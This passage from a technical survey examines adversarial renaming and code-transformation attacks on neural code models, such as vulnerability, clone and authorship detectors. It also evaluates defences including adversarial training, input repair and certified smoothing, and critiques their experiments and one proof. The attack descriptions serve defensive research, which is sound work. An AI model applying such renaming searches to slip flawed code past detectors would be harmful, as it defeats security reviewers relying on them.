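Naturalness still affects how often a failure matters in practice. A detector that fails only on names like `scsqbhj` may work well on a company's own code, but one that fails when `buffer` is renamed `queue` probably won't. An experimenter could estimate the risk in ordinary use by sampling names that developers choose, or by using rewrites mined from real commits, as some tests of coding agents do.

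### Strange names as unfamiliar inputs

Using absurd names is open to objection even for measurement. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM succeeds so often because its unnatural names create inputs unlike the model's training data, and models tend to do badly on such inputs. On this view, the attack's success is evidence that the model handles unfamiliar text poorly, but little evidence of whether it understands ordinary code.

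An attacker can exploit errors caused by unfamiliar text, but the cause matters for deciding how to improve the model. If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on a wider variety of names might be enough. If the model relies on the name `sort` to conclude that a function sorts, adding random strings to the training data may not stop it from relying on familiar names that are misleading.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by using familiar names in the wrong places. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) introduces a test framework called Face/Off with two main conditions. One replaces identifiers with natural names of similar meaning. The other takes names from an unrelated piece of code and assigns them by type and order of appearance, so the names may be ordinary but suggest the wrong purpose. An exploratory condition shuffles the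 names already in the program. Because shuffling adds no names, new vocabulary cannot explain a change in the model's answer, although the combinations of names may still be unusual.

Results from earlier attacks suggest that unfamiliar names only partly explain why these attacks succeed. In Wen and colleagues' greedy search, names chosen by similarity worked almost as well as random strings, although some of them may also be odd. CODA takes its names from real programs in the target model's training data, but was far less successful when it chose those programs at random. The names were familiar in both cases, so their association with the other label, together with CODA's structural changes, must have contributed.

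*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports more mixed results for language models. It examined cases where the models gave wrong answers both with and without adversarial renaming. Averaged over the models, confidence in these wrong answers fell with renaming on 26 of 50 tasks and rose on the other 24. It should usually have fallen if unfamiliar names simply made models less certain. SmolLM3-3B became less confident on 25 of 36 tasks, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became more confident on 30 of 49. The study concludes that adversarial renaming produces confident errors only when it both disrupts the identifiers and shifts the meaning they suggest.

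## Training models to withstand rewrites

A developer can prepare a code model for attacks by training it on rewritten programs, keeping each original program's correct answer. In data augmentation, the developer adds randomly rewritten copies of the training programs. In adversarial training, they search for the rewrite of each program that most increases the model's current error and train on it.

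### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights *w* that minimize the average loss. Adversarial training changes what the average covers:

min over *w* of E[ max over *q* in *Q* of *L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*) ]

*Q* is the set of permitted rewrites, and E is the average over training programs *x* with correct answers *y*. The maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the two steps alternate:

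1. Take a small batch of training programs.
2. Inner search: with the weights fixed, look for the rewrite of each program that gives the highest loss.
3. Outer update: adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on those rewrites.
4. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the worst rewrite may have changed with the weights.

The difference between adversarial training and data augmentation matters most when harmful rewrites are rare. Suppose 1 of 100 permitted names misleads the model on a certain function. If data augmentation gives the function a random name on each of ten passes through the data, the harmful name has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of never coming up. Adversarial training with a good inner search would find it on the first pass.

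The search takes a lot of computation, though. The greedy attack described earlier needs up to 300 runs of the model for a function with ten variables and 30 candidate names each. At that rate, each pass through the 21,854 training functions in Devign would take about 6.6 million runs, compared with 21,854 in ordinary training. Developers therefore use a search that takes less computation, but it may miss the worst rewrite and leave the model vulnerable to it.

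### Training against sequences of transformations

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train against an adversary who may apply *k* transformations in sequence. The eight transformations rename a local variable, parameter or field, insert dead code or a print statement, wrap the function in a `try` block, unroll one iteration of a `while` loop, or replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison. With *k* = 5, there are 8^5 = 32,768 possible sequences, not counting the choice of names.

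To separate the two choices, they turn each rewritten program into a sketch, a program with a hole where a name or piece of text belongs. Inserting dead code, for example, gives `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }`. For each sketch, the adversary fills the holes with a gradient step like the one in DAMP.

Several shortcuts make this affordable during training:

- They train with *k* = 1, so each program has at most eight sketches, which they prepare in advance.
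- They choose new names for the holes only after every one or two passes through the data, so the names suit a slightly older version of the model.
- They pick the transformation that gives the highest loss on a whole batch, although a different one may be worse for a particular program.
- They give the loss on the original programs a weight of 0.4 and the loss on the rewritten ones a weight of 0.6, to protect performance on ordinary code.

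They tested only one task, predicting a method's name from its body, on two Java and two Python datasets. The table shows F1 scores on Java code from CodeSearchNet. Code2seq reads paths through the program's syntax tree instead of its tokens. The attacks in the last two columns use gradients from the model under test.

| Model | Training | No attack | One transformation | Five transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
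| Sequence-to-sequence | Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Random augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Worst transformation, random names | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Worst transformation, names from gradients | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq | Random augmentation | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
| code2seq | Worst transformation, random names | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
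| code2seq | Worst transformation, names from gradients | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Training against one transformation also helped against five, so the first shortcut is reasonable. Performance on the original programs did not drop. Random augmentation barely helped code2seq.

Gradients account for only part of the improvement. Under the attack with one transformation, the sequence-to-sequence model gained 15.6 points from the full gradient-based method and 12.9 from the version with random names. Both versions also raised its score without any attack by about six points, so some of the benefit may come from a richer training set that makes the model better in general. Code2seq gained less, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest may be because a single edit can change several paths through the syntax tree.

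The scores under five transformations are upper limits, because the attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried 50, the best sequence-to-sequence model's score fell from 29.7 to 27.4. Both attacks also used the same eight transformations as the training, so the results don't show how well the models withstand other transformations.

### Abstaining and ignoring irrelevant code

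Adversarial training helped less with type inference, where a model predicts the type of each variable or expression, such as number or string. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found that it improved robustness by only 0 to 7%, depending on the model. They attribute this to the size of the input, since a model that processes hundreds of lines for every prediction can react to an edit anywhere in them. In their example, renaming a string parameter from `hex` to `color` made a model predict that it was a number. The model also got the type of the `substring` function wrong.

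Their method combines adversarial training with two other changes. The model may abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which they set to reach a chosen accuracy on the predictions it does make. They also remove the parts of the program that a prediction doesn't need:

1. Represent the program as a graph, with edges that follow the syntax tree, link uses of the same variable and link `return` statements to their function.
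2. Use gradients to measure how much each node matters to a prediction.
3. Find the smallest set of edges that still connects every important node to the place where the model makes the prediction. An integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, does this in less than a second.
4. Delete the other edges and continue with adversarial training on the smaller graphs. Repeat until no more edges can go.

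To predict the return type of `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, a model only needs to know that the code calls a function named `parseInt` with two arguments. Once no path leads from `hex` to this prediction, renaming `hex` can't affect it, even to a name that the inner search never tried. The rule for deleting edges depends on the kinds of node they connect, not their names, so renaming can't restore an edge.

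One such model makes predictions for only the easier cases. Bielik and Vechev therefore add its predictions to the programs as annotations, remove the cases it has solved and train another model on the rest. The later model can use these annotations. For example, if `parseInt` is annotated as returning a number, the model can infer the type of `v` in `v = parseInt(...)`.

The full method improved robustness by 15% while preserving high accuracy. Here, robustness means that the model either answers correctly or abstains after every permitted change. A model that always abstained would therefore be perfectly robust, so the result has to be read together with the share of cases the model answers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that Bielik and Vechev's adversary searches greedily among a few candidates. Types often depend on a few nearby tokens, whereas a memory error may involve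 statements far apart, so a vulnerability detector could probably discard much less of its input than a type predictor could.

Another way to teach a model when to abstain is to train it on code from outside its task. In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui and Yu (2021) add unlabelled programs to the training data and penalise the model when a score computed from its outputs fails to separate them from the labelled ones. The model can then answer "I don't know" when a program scores low.

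### Perturbing embeddings

Searching through real names is slow because names are discrete. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid this with a method called SPACE, which changes the embeddings of names inside the network. The inner problem becomes

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*w*, *e*(*x*) + δ, *y*)

where *e*(*x*) is the list of embeddings for the program's tokens, δ is a shift added to them and ε limits the size of the shift. Because δ can change by any small amount, ordinary gradient steps work:

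1. Start with a shift of zero for every identifier.
2. Run the model and move each shift in the direction that raises the loss. If a shift becomes too large, scale it back to the limit.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and average the gradients for the model's weights along the way.
4. Update the weights with that average.

SPACE adapts this to code with two restrictions. It doesn't shift keywords, since changing `while` could change what the program does, and it gives every occurrence of an identifier the same shift, as renaming would. Without these restrictions, each token would get its own shift.

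| Training | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.08% | 64.06% |
| Data augmentation | 63.25% | 63.47% |
| Gradient-based shifts to all tokens | 64.85% | 64.45% |
| Random shifts to identifiers | 64.57% | 65.08% |
| SPACE | 66.01% | 66.12% |

These accuracies are for defect detection on unmodified functions. Li and colleagues call the dataset Defects4J, but they cite the paper that introduced Devign, and CodeBERT's 62.08% matches its published accuracy on the CodeXGLUE version of Devign. If they used that version's 2,732 test functions, CodeBERT classified about 39 more functions correctly with SPACE than with random shifts. An accuracy of 65% on that many functions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gains over the closest alternatives are uncertain.

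SPACE's benefit is clearer under renaming. It raised CodeBERT's score from 27.2 to 32.6 on a Python code-search test that replaces the names of function arguments with placeholders, while CodeBERT's average on ordinary code search rose only from 69.3 to 70.2. Li and colleagues also report that SPACE reduced the success rate of the ALERT attack by more than 10%.

A model can resist every small shift and still fail on a real name, because the embedding of that name may lie outside the permitted range. SPACE also keeps the number of tokens in each identifier fixed, so it can't represent a change from a one-token name to a three-token one. Because it shifts only identifiers, it doesn't train the model on changed loops or reordered statements.

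### Training on changes of coding style

This kind of training is harder for authorship attribution, which predicts who wrote a program. The model relies on style to identify the author, but an attacker can hide their own style or imitate someone else's. The correct author stays the same after such a change, so the training has to teach the model to rely on habits that survive it.

*RoPGen* (2022) describes a method that trains the network on programs with altered coding styles (data augmentation) and changes the gradients used to update it (gradient augmentation). The paper reports that, in tests on four datasets, this significantly improved the resistance of two neural attribution methods to both imitation and hiding. Training one of the models took 65.5 seconds without the defence and 5,876 seconds with it, about 90 times as long.

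### Do the gains carry over to other rewrites?

All these defences may protect a model only against the kinds of rewrites it was trained on. A model trained on renamed variables, for example, may learn to handle those particular renamings without learning to ignore names in general. Risse and Böhme (2023) tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* by using one transformation for training and another for testing.

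They fine-tuned six models, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, on Devign and on VulDeePecker, another collection of C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities. Their 11 transformations include renaming parameters, reordering them, inserting code that never runs, adding or removing comments, and moving the body into a separate function. They applied each transformation to every training function and tested the resulting model on functions rewritten with the same transformation and with each of the others.

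| Training functions | Test functions | Change in accuracy, Devign | Change in F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Transformed | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Transformed | Same transformation | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Transformed | Different transformation | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the same transformation applied to the test code restored an average of 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the two transformations differed, the loss was 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker than with no augmentation. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to features that the training transformation introduces.

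These percentages are averages of the six models' own percentages, so models with small losses can have a large effect on the average. On VulDeePecker, the average loss grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points, an increase of about 37%, while CoTexT's loss more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2.0 points. Two of the six models did slightly better after training on a different transformation. The result is more consistent on Devign, where all six did worse.

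The design may also exaggerate the problem. As Risse and Böhme describe it, the transformed functions replace the originals in training, whereas developers usually keep the originals and add the transformed ones. A model trained only on functions with an added comment, for instance, may perform worse on any function without that comment, whatever else has changed. Their procedure doesn't measure how such a model performs on the original test functions, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of the new transformation.

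Training on a mixture of transformations worked better. Risse and Böhme applied a random transformation to each training function, holding one transformation back for testing, and the models recovered part of the lost accuracy on Devign. Some of this recovery may have come from the held-out transformation resembling those used in training, since several of the 11 add some kind of comment.

They did not test adversarial training or use a search to produce their test functions. Renaming lowered the models' accuracy by only about one point, far less than the renaming attacks described earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training overfits in the same way. But it does show that a defence can look successful when tested on the transformation used to train it and still fail on another. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results can't rule out that their defence has this weakness.

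### Fine-tuning on the output of attacks

Duan and colleagues more recently tested whether a defence against one attack helps against others. They split each test set in half and ran Strike, CODA, ITGen, BeamAttack and ALERT on the first half, wherever an attack could handle the task. For each attack, they then fine-tuned a separate copy of each target model on the original training data plus that attack's output. If an attack had failed on an input, they used the variant that had come closest to succeeding. The final test used each attack's successful variants from the second half.

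In clone detection, training on one attack's variants appeared to help against other attacks. Models trained on ITGen's variants correctly classified an average of 77.69% of Strike's variants, and those trained on BeamAttack's averaged 75.06%. ITGen and BeamAttack only rename identifiers, while Strike also changes the code's structure. After training on Strike's variants, CodeGPT classified 89.78% of them correctly and CodeT5 92.24%. CodeGPT also reached 93.58% on CODA's variants and 91.42% on ALERT's. Accuracy on the original pairs did not fall.

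In vulnerability detection, models trained on Strike's output averaged 68.62% accuracy on Strike's variants, compared with 55.36% for models trained on CODA's output and 50.84% for those trained on ALERT's. CodeGPT's accuracy on the original functions fell slightly, from 65.23% to 64.28%, while CodeT5's rose from 63.62% to 63.87%.

This test is much easier than a new attack, so the results conflict less with Risse and Böhme than they seem to. The test variants must have come from attacks on the original models, because the retrained model would have zero accuracy on variants from successful attacks against it. The original models were wrong on all of them, so almost any change to the weights could only help. Yefet and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred even between models trained on the same data, which suggests that retraining alone might correct many of these errors.

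The summarization results follow the same pattern. Every test variant had reduced the original model's BLEU-4 score to 0. CodeGPT scored 9.85 on Strike's variants after retraining on Strike's output, 9.48 after retraining on BeamAttack's and 9.46 after retraining on ALERT's, so the choice of attack made little difference. In vulnerability detection, the 50.84% after training on ALERT's output is about what a model would get by guessing. Duan and colleagues report no control model fine-tuned again without adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much of each improvement comes from retraining alone.

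In clone detection, a model could also learn about the test code from the half of the test set used for training, because the pairs in BigCloneBench reuse a limited number of code fragments and the two halves may share some of them.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured performance on fixed sets of variants, not robustness over the whole test set. Their results show that the retrained models no longer fail on many old adversarial examples, but how hard it is to find new ones remains unknown.

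### Fine-tuning language models on perturbed prompts

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, February 2026) includes the missing control. It compares base models with copies fine-tuned on ordinary data and copies fine-tuned on perturbed data. The study used five open models with one to seven billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. The training set contained about 30,000 programming instructions with answers.

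The perturbations change the English instructions, not the code, so they are not semantics-preserving program transformations. They include typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. The table shows average pass@1 on 161 HumanEval problems and the relative loss caused by the perturbations, averaged over the models.

| Model | Original prompts | Perturbed prompts | Relative loss |
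|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on perturbed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on perturbed data raised pass@1 on perturbed prompts by 20.6 points over the base models, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 20.1. The perturbations added half a point, and they lowered pass@1 on the original prompts by one point.

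The relative loss exaggerates this gain because it also shrinks when performance on the original prompts gets worse. Calculated from the average scores, it falls from 14.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.4% with perturbed data. It would have fallen only to 13.3% if performance on the original prompts had stayed at 30.9%, so about two thirds of the drop comes from worse performance on those prompts.

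The averages combine models that responded differently. Training on perturbed data instead of ordinary data raised CodeLlama-7B's score on perturbed prompts from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered its score on the original prompts by 2.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B did worse on both sets of prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of perturbation helps with others. These are the pass@1 scores for StarCoderBase-1B:

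| Fine-tuning data | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Training on character changes helped slightly with typing errors but made the model worse at everything else. Training on the mixture did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every kind of perturbed prompt. This resembles Risse and Böhme's findings on code, where the benefits of training transferred poorly from a single transformation but partly from a mixture. However, these results come from one small model, and a difference of one percentage point corresponds to fewer than two problems.

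### What a fair evaluation needs

A fair evaluation must rerun the attack on the trained model, with the same number of queries as before. An attacker will look for new names that fool this model, and testing it on the old variants can't show whether any exist. If the attack uses gradients, the experimenter should also run one that doesn't, because training can make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing its errors.

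The attack used for testing must also include transformations that the model has not seen in training, because an attacker can switch to those if the model resists only the families it trained on. Holding back one of 11 transformations is a weak test if the training includes a similar one, so it is better to hold back a whole family. For example, a developer could train on renaming and dead code, then test on loop conversions and reordered statements.

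Accuracy on the original programs shows how much the defence harms ordinary performance. The comparison should include a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. Without that baseline, Liu and colleagues' results would appear to show a large benefit from training on perturbed data.

A vulnerability detector must also notice small edits that introduce or fix a vulnerability. Risse and Böhme paired the vulnerable functions from Devign with their repaired versions. Models trained on the usual data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set but only 43.4% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Unreliable labels account for part of the difficulty, since Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable by hand and could confirm only 68. Training a model to give the same answer after every rewrite could make it worse at noticing these edits.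 In the FFmpeg example, a good detector should ignore the change from `nbits` to `mp3` but change its answer when a developer replaces `av_malloc` with `av_mallocz`.

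## Defences applied when the model is used, and certified guarantees

A company that uses someone else's code model usually can't retrain it, so adversarial training is usually not an option, but it can change the model's input. Some defences rewrite a copy of each incoming program before the model processes it, while others make many altered copies and combine the model's outputs. A faulty rewrite can't break the original program, because only copies are changed, but it can remove information the model needs.

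### Hiding all the names

The simplest defence is a preprocessor that replaces each program's variable names with canonical ones (`v1`, `v2` and so on) in order of first appearance. Two versions of a function that differ only in their variable names then become the same text, so a deterministic model must give both the same answer, however many variables the attacker renames.

Yefet and colleagues tested a cruder version on code2vec, replacing every variable name with "UNK". They applied it to the existing model and to a copy trained without variable names, and compared both with other defences against their attack, DAMP.

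| Defence | F1 without an attack | Predictions that survive untargeted renaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% |
| Hide names from the existing model | 80.0 | 100% |
| Hide names in training as well | 90.4 | 100% |
| Replace an outlier name | 97.9 | 74.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% |

The undefended model scored 100 because the test used only methods it had named correctly. Hiding the names lowered the score by 20 points, and training the model without them recovered about half of that. Restricting the vocabulary to common names did not help. With 100,000 names left, untargeted renaming still succeeded 97% of the time.

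Replacing names with placeholders hurts a model's performance more when the task depends on the information in those names. A detector that looks for leaked secrets may recognise `log(password)` as a flaw, but `log(v1)` doesn't show that the logged value is secret. CodeBERT also performed much worse at code search when Lu and colleagues replaced names with placeholders.

### Replacing an outlier name

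Yefet and colleagues' outlier defence hides only the name that fits its surroundings least. For each variable *z*, it computes

*d*(*z*) = ‖ (average vector of the other names and literals) − (vector of *z*) ‖

If the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold, the defence replaces the corresponding variable with "UNK". Yefet and colleagues set the threshold to 2.7, which lowered the F1 score on ordinary code by about 2%.

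Whether this defence is the sweet spot they describe depends on how many inputs come from attackers. As a rough guide, multiplying the two figures in the table gives about 73 for the outlier defence under attack, compared with 90 for a model trained without names. The outlier defence does better overall only if fewer than about 30% of inputs are attacks. Its protection also varies with the label the attacker aims for. It cut the success rate of renaming attacks from 90% to almost zero for `mergeFrom`, but only from 44% to 40% for `load`.

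Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the model but not to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could discard every candidate name whose distance is above the threshold. They could also add an unused variable with an absurd name as a decoy. The defence replaces at most one name per program, so it would replace the decoy and leave the harmful name in place.

### CodeDenoise

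Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, present CodeDenoise, which they designed mainly to correct a model's ordinary mistakes. In their example, a classifier mistakes a bubble sort for a selection sort, and the variable `a1_selection` contributes most to the error. When CodeDenoise renames it `count`, the classifier gives the right answer. The method works as follows:

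1. Make as many copies of the program as it has identifiers, and give one randomly chosen identifier in each copy a random new name. If the most common label among the copies differs from the original label, treat the original label as suspect.
2. Rank the identifiers in a suspect program by how much attention the model pays to them.
3. Hide the top identifier and let a separate copy of CodeBERT suggest a replacement. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned this copy only on programs that the target model classifies correctly.
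4. If the replacement changes the label, return the new label. Otherwise, keep the replacement if it lowers the model's confidence in the old label, and continue with the next identifier.

The last two steps resemble the greedy search an attacker uses. CodeDenoise runs this search only on inputs whose predicted labels it has already flagged as suspect. When Tian and colleagues applied the search to every input in a defect prediction task, it made 13.32% of the correct predictions wrong, compared with 0.28% for the full method.

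Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of wrong predictions and made 0.09% of correct ones wrong, taking 0.48 seconds per input on average. In a small test on three defect prediction models, it flagged 90.59% of ALERT's adversarial examples and corrected 56.17% of them. CodeDenoise needs the model's attention weights, so a company that can reach the model only through a public interface can't use it.

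### Repair by a language model

EP-Shield, from Mu and colleagues, uses a language model to find names that an attacker may have changed and replace them with names an experienced programmer might have chosen. It can also score how natural names are. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 repair adversarial examples and kept the repairs that restored the target model's correct answer, more than 46,000 in total. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on half of these examples and tested it on the rest.

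The table shows how often each defence restored the correct output of CodeBERT, averaged over four renaming attacks.

| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Repair by GPT-4 | Repair by EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.32% | 96.73% | 98.81% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% |
| Summarization | 74.74% | 92.02% | 91.08% |

EP-Shield also restored 87% to 99.5% of vulnerability predictions after RNNS, an attack that was not in its training data. The attacks had targeted the undefended models, as in Duan and colleagues' retraining tests, so almost any further change to the code might have undone them. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen restored 64% to 81% of CodeBERT's clone predictions, depending on the attack. Renaming the same identifiers at random would be a useful control.

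In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, the repair went well beyond undoing the attack. The attacker had renamed a Java method that turns four bytes into a number from `float4` to `f256`, and its parameter `d` to `j`. EP-Shield renamed the method and all seven of its variables and parameters, including six that the attacker had not changed. The new names, such as `byte1` and `mantissa`, led to a better summary than the original names had.

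This thoroughness is a disadvantage when the original names are evidence, as in authorship attribution, where EP-Shield restored only 69% to 77% of CodeBERT's predictions. Mu and colleagues don't report how accurate the target models are on ordinary programs after repair, so it is unclear how much repair reduces accuracy on other tasks. The repair model is also about 56 times the size of CodeBERT, the model it protects.

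### From noisy images to edited names

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. In image recognition, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture and return the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the picture hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. With two labels, the vote is safe against any change smaller than

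*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

ENBECOME, which Han and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this idea to renaming. Their certified radius is the number of identifiers that an attacker may rename in any way without changing the vote. The method needs only the model's labels:

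1. Choose 90% of the identifiers at random. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each, and make the same change wherever the identifier occurs.
2. Repeat this to make *N* copies, normally 100, and ask the model to label each.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the number of votes for the correct label to estimate a lower bound *p*_low and an upper bound *p*_high on the probability that the model labels a random copy correctly.
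5. Find the largest number of renamed identifiers, *r*, that still passes the test below.

In one of their examples, inserting a character turns `env` into `enQv`. In their illustration, only a function's own variables and parameters count as identifiers, not the functions it calls. Leaving out called functions matters for vulnerability detection because `av_malloc` and `av_mallocz`, the names before and after the FFmpeg repair, differ by one inserted letter.

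### Calculating a radius

Suppose a function has *h* identifiers and each copy retains *k* of them unedited. If an attacker renames *r* identifiers, the chance that a copy retains at least one of the attacker's names is

β = 1 − C(*h* − *r*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Han and colleagues certify *r* renamings if

*p*_low − β × *p*_high > 0.5

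For a function with ten identifiers, of which each copy retains one, β = *r*/10. Suppose the bounds are 0.95 and 0.99:

- For *r* = 4, the result is 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.554, which passes.
- For *r* = 5, the result is 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.455, which fails.

The certified radius is therefore 4. These bounds require more than 100 copies, because even a unanimous vote of 100 gives a lower bound of 0.933 at the confidence level that Han and colleagues use. A radius of 4 would still be certified with that bound, at about 0.533.

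Han and colleagues define *k* inconsistently. In their definition, the *k* chosen identifiers are the ones to perturb, but in their proof they are the ones retained. If *k* counted the nine edited identifiers, β would be 0.9 for a single renaming, and the test would give 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.059. Hardly any function of this size would then have a positive radius, so the radii they report must come from counting the retained identifiers.

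### Two gaps in the proof

The proof compares each copy of the original program with a copy of the attacked program that retains the same identifiers. If the attacker changed none of the retained names, it treats the two copies as identical, so the model must give both the same label. Only copies that retain a changed name can lose a correct vote. Two steps of this argument fail for the method as Han and colleagues describe it. (This criticism is independent analysis, not a finding from a published source.)

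The copies are identical only if the edits completely hide the changed names. ENBECOME's character edits leave traces of them. In the FFmpeg example, the attacker renamed `inverse` to `CPUArchState`. After one insertion each, these might become `invQerse` and `CPUArchStQate`, which are still easy to tell apart. The attacker's name can therefore influence a copy that the proof treats as unaffected. Han and colleagues point out that a series of character edits can turn any name into any other, but the proof requires random edits to both names to produce the same results with the same probabilities.

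Replacing each selected identifier with a placeholder that doesn't depend on its old name would close this gap. But the model would also lose the traces of the original names, so the experiments would have to be repeated.

The proof also makes a mistake with probabilities. The share of correct votes can fall by at most the probability that a copy of the original both retains an identifier the attacker has renamed and is labelled correctly by the model. Han and colleagues bound this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the two events. That is valid if the events are independent, but the model's answer may well depend on which name the copy contains.

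Suppose a model is right only when a copy retains one particular name out of ten, and the attacker changes that name. The model is right on 10% of copies, and 10% of copies retain the changed name. These are the same copies, so the joint probability is 10%, but the product of the two probabilities is 1%.

This mistake can produce a false certificate. Suppose a function has 20 identifiers and each copy keeps only one of them. The model labels a copy correctly if the kept name is one of 12 helpful ones, so it is right on 60% of copies. For simplicity, assume that both bounds equal this true value and that the edits hide names completely. For three renamings, β = 3/20 = 0.15, and the published test gives 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.51, which passes. But if the attacker changes three of the helpful names to unhelpful ones, the model is right on only 9 in 20 copies, or 45%, and the vote gives the wrong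 label.

A safer test drops the factor for the model's accuracy:

*p*_low − β > 0.5

The safer test is valid because the joint probability can't be larger than β, the probability that a copy retains a changed name. In the false certificate above, it gives 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 for three renamings, so it correctly declines to certify them and certifies only one. For the earlier function with ten identifiers, it gives 0.55 for *r* = 4 and 0.45 for *r* = 5, so the radius stays at 4. The two tests differ little when the model is nearly always right on the copies, and more when the vote is close. The safer test still requires edits that hide names completely.

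Even with a corrected proof and a perfect model, the certified radius must be less than half the number of identifiers if each copy retains one original name. Canonical renaming protects against changes to all the identifiers and runs the model only once. Smoothing is therefore worthwhile only if the retained names, or the traces that the edits leave, make the model more accurate.

### Measured results and running cost

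The gaps in the proof don't affect the measured attack results. Han and colleagues tested CodeBERT against MHM, ALERT and CODA, and compared ENBECOME with two training methods described earlier, RoPGen and SPACE. The attack success rates (ASR) below are averages over the three attacks.

| Defence | Defect detection: accuracy | Defect detection: ASR | Clone detection: accuracy | Clone detection: ASR |
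|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 42.43% | 96.72% | 21.51% |
| RoPGen | 63.40% | 21.77% | 97.30% | 5.54% |
| SPACE | 64.23% | 27.29% | 97.05% | 12.47% |
| ENBECOME | 62.15% | 9.74% | 96.72% | 1.33% |

(Han and colleagues give 3.52% as RoPGen's average ASR for clone detection, but their three separate rates average 5.54%. They also describe a 0.29% drop in accuracy for defect detection, where their own figures show a rise of that size.)

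The result for clone detection is strong, as accuracy is high and very few attacks succeed. In defect detection, the attack success rate falls from 42.43% to 9.74%, which raises robust accuracy from about 36% to 56%. This is hardly better than labelling every function "not vulnerable", which would be about 55% accurate.

The same problem affects the larger models. ENBECOME cut ALERT's success rate from 86.54% to 30.04% on StarCoder and from 68.74% to 28.65% on CodeLlama. But both models had an accuracy of about 50% or lower on this two-label task, with or without the defence.

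The average certified radius was 1.63 for defect detection, where functions had 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 for clone detection, where the average was 8.20 identifiers. Han and colleagues interpret the first figure as proof that changing no more than 1.63 identifiers is ineffective. That doesn't hold for every function, because some have a smaller radius than the average. Because the proof has gaps, these figures are not yet reliable guarantees for any function.

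Labelling 100 copies took ENBECOME 0.724 seconds per function for defect detection and 1.535 seconds per pair for clone detection, compared with 0.010 to 0.016 seconds for models defended by training. Han and colleagues count the time to create the edited copies separately, as preparation. Creating them took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions in defect detection, and unlike training, this step has to be repeated for every new function. The total time is therefore about 2.05 seconds per function. SPACE needed 2,240 seconds of extra training, so ENBECOME becomes slower overall after about 1,100 functions.

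### Attacks that take the defence into account

Neither Han and colleagues, who use a vote, nor Mu and colleagues, who use a repair model, describe an attack designed to defeat their defence. Yefet and colleagues and Tian and colleagues also ran their tests with attacks that did not account for the defence. An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the search.

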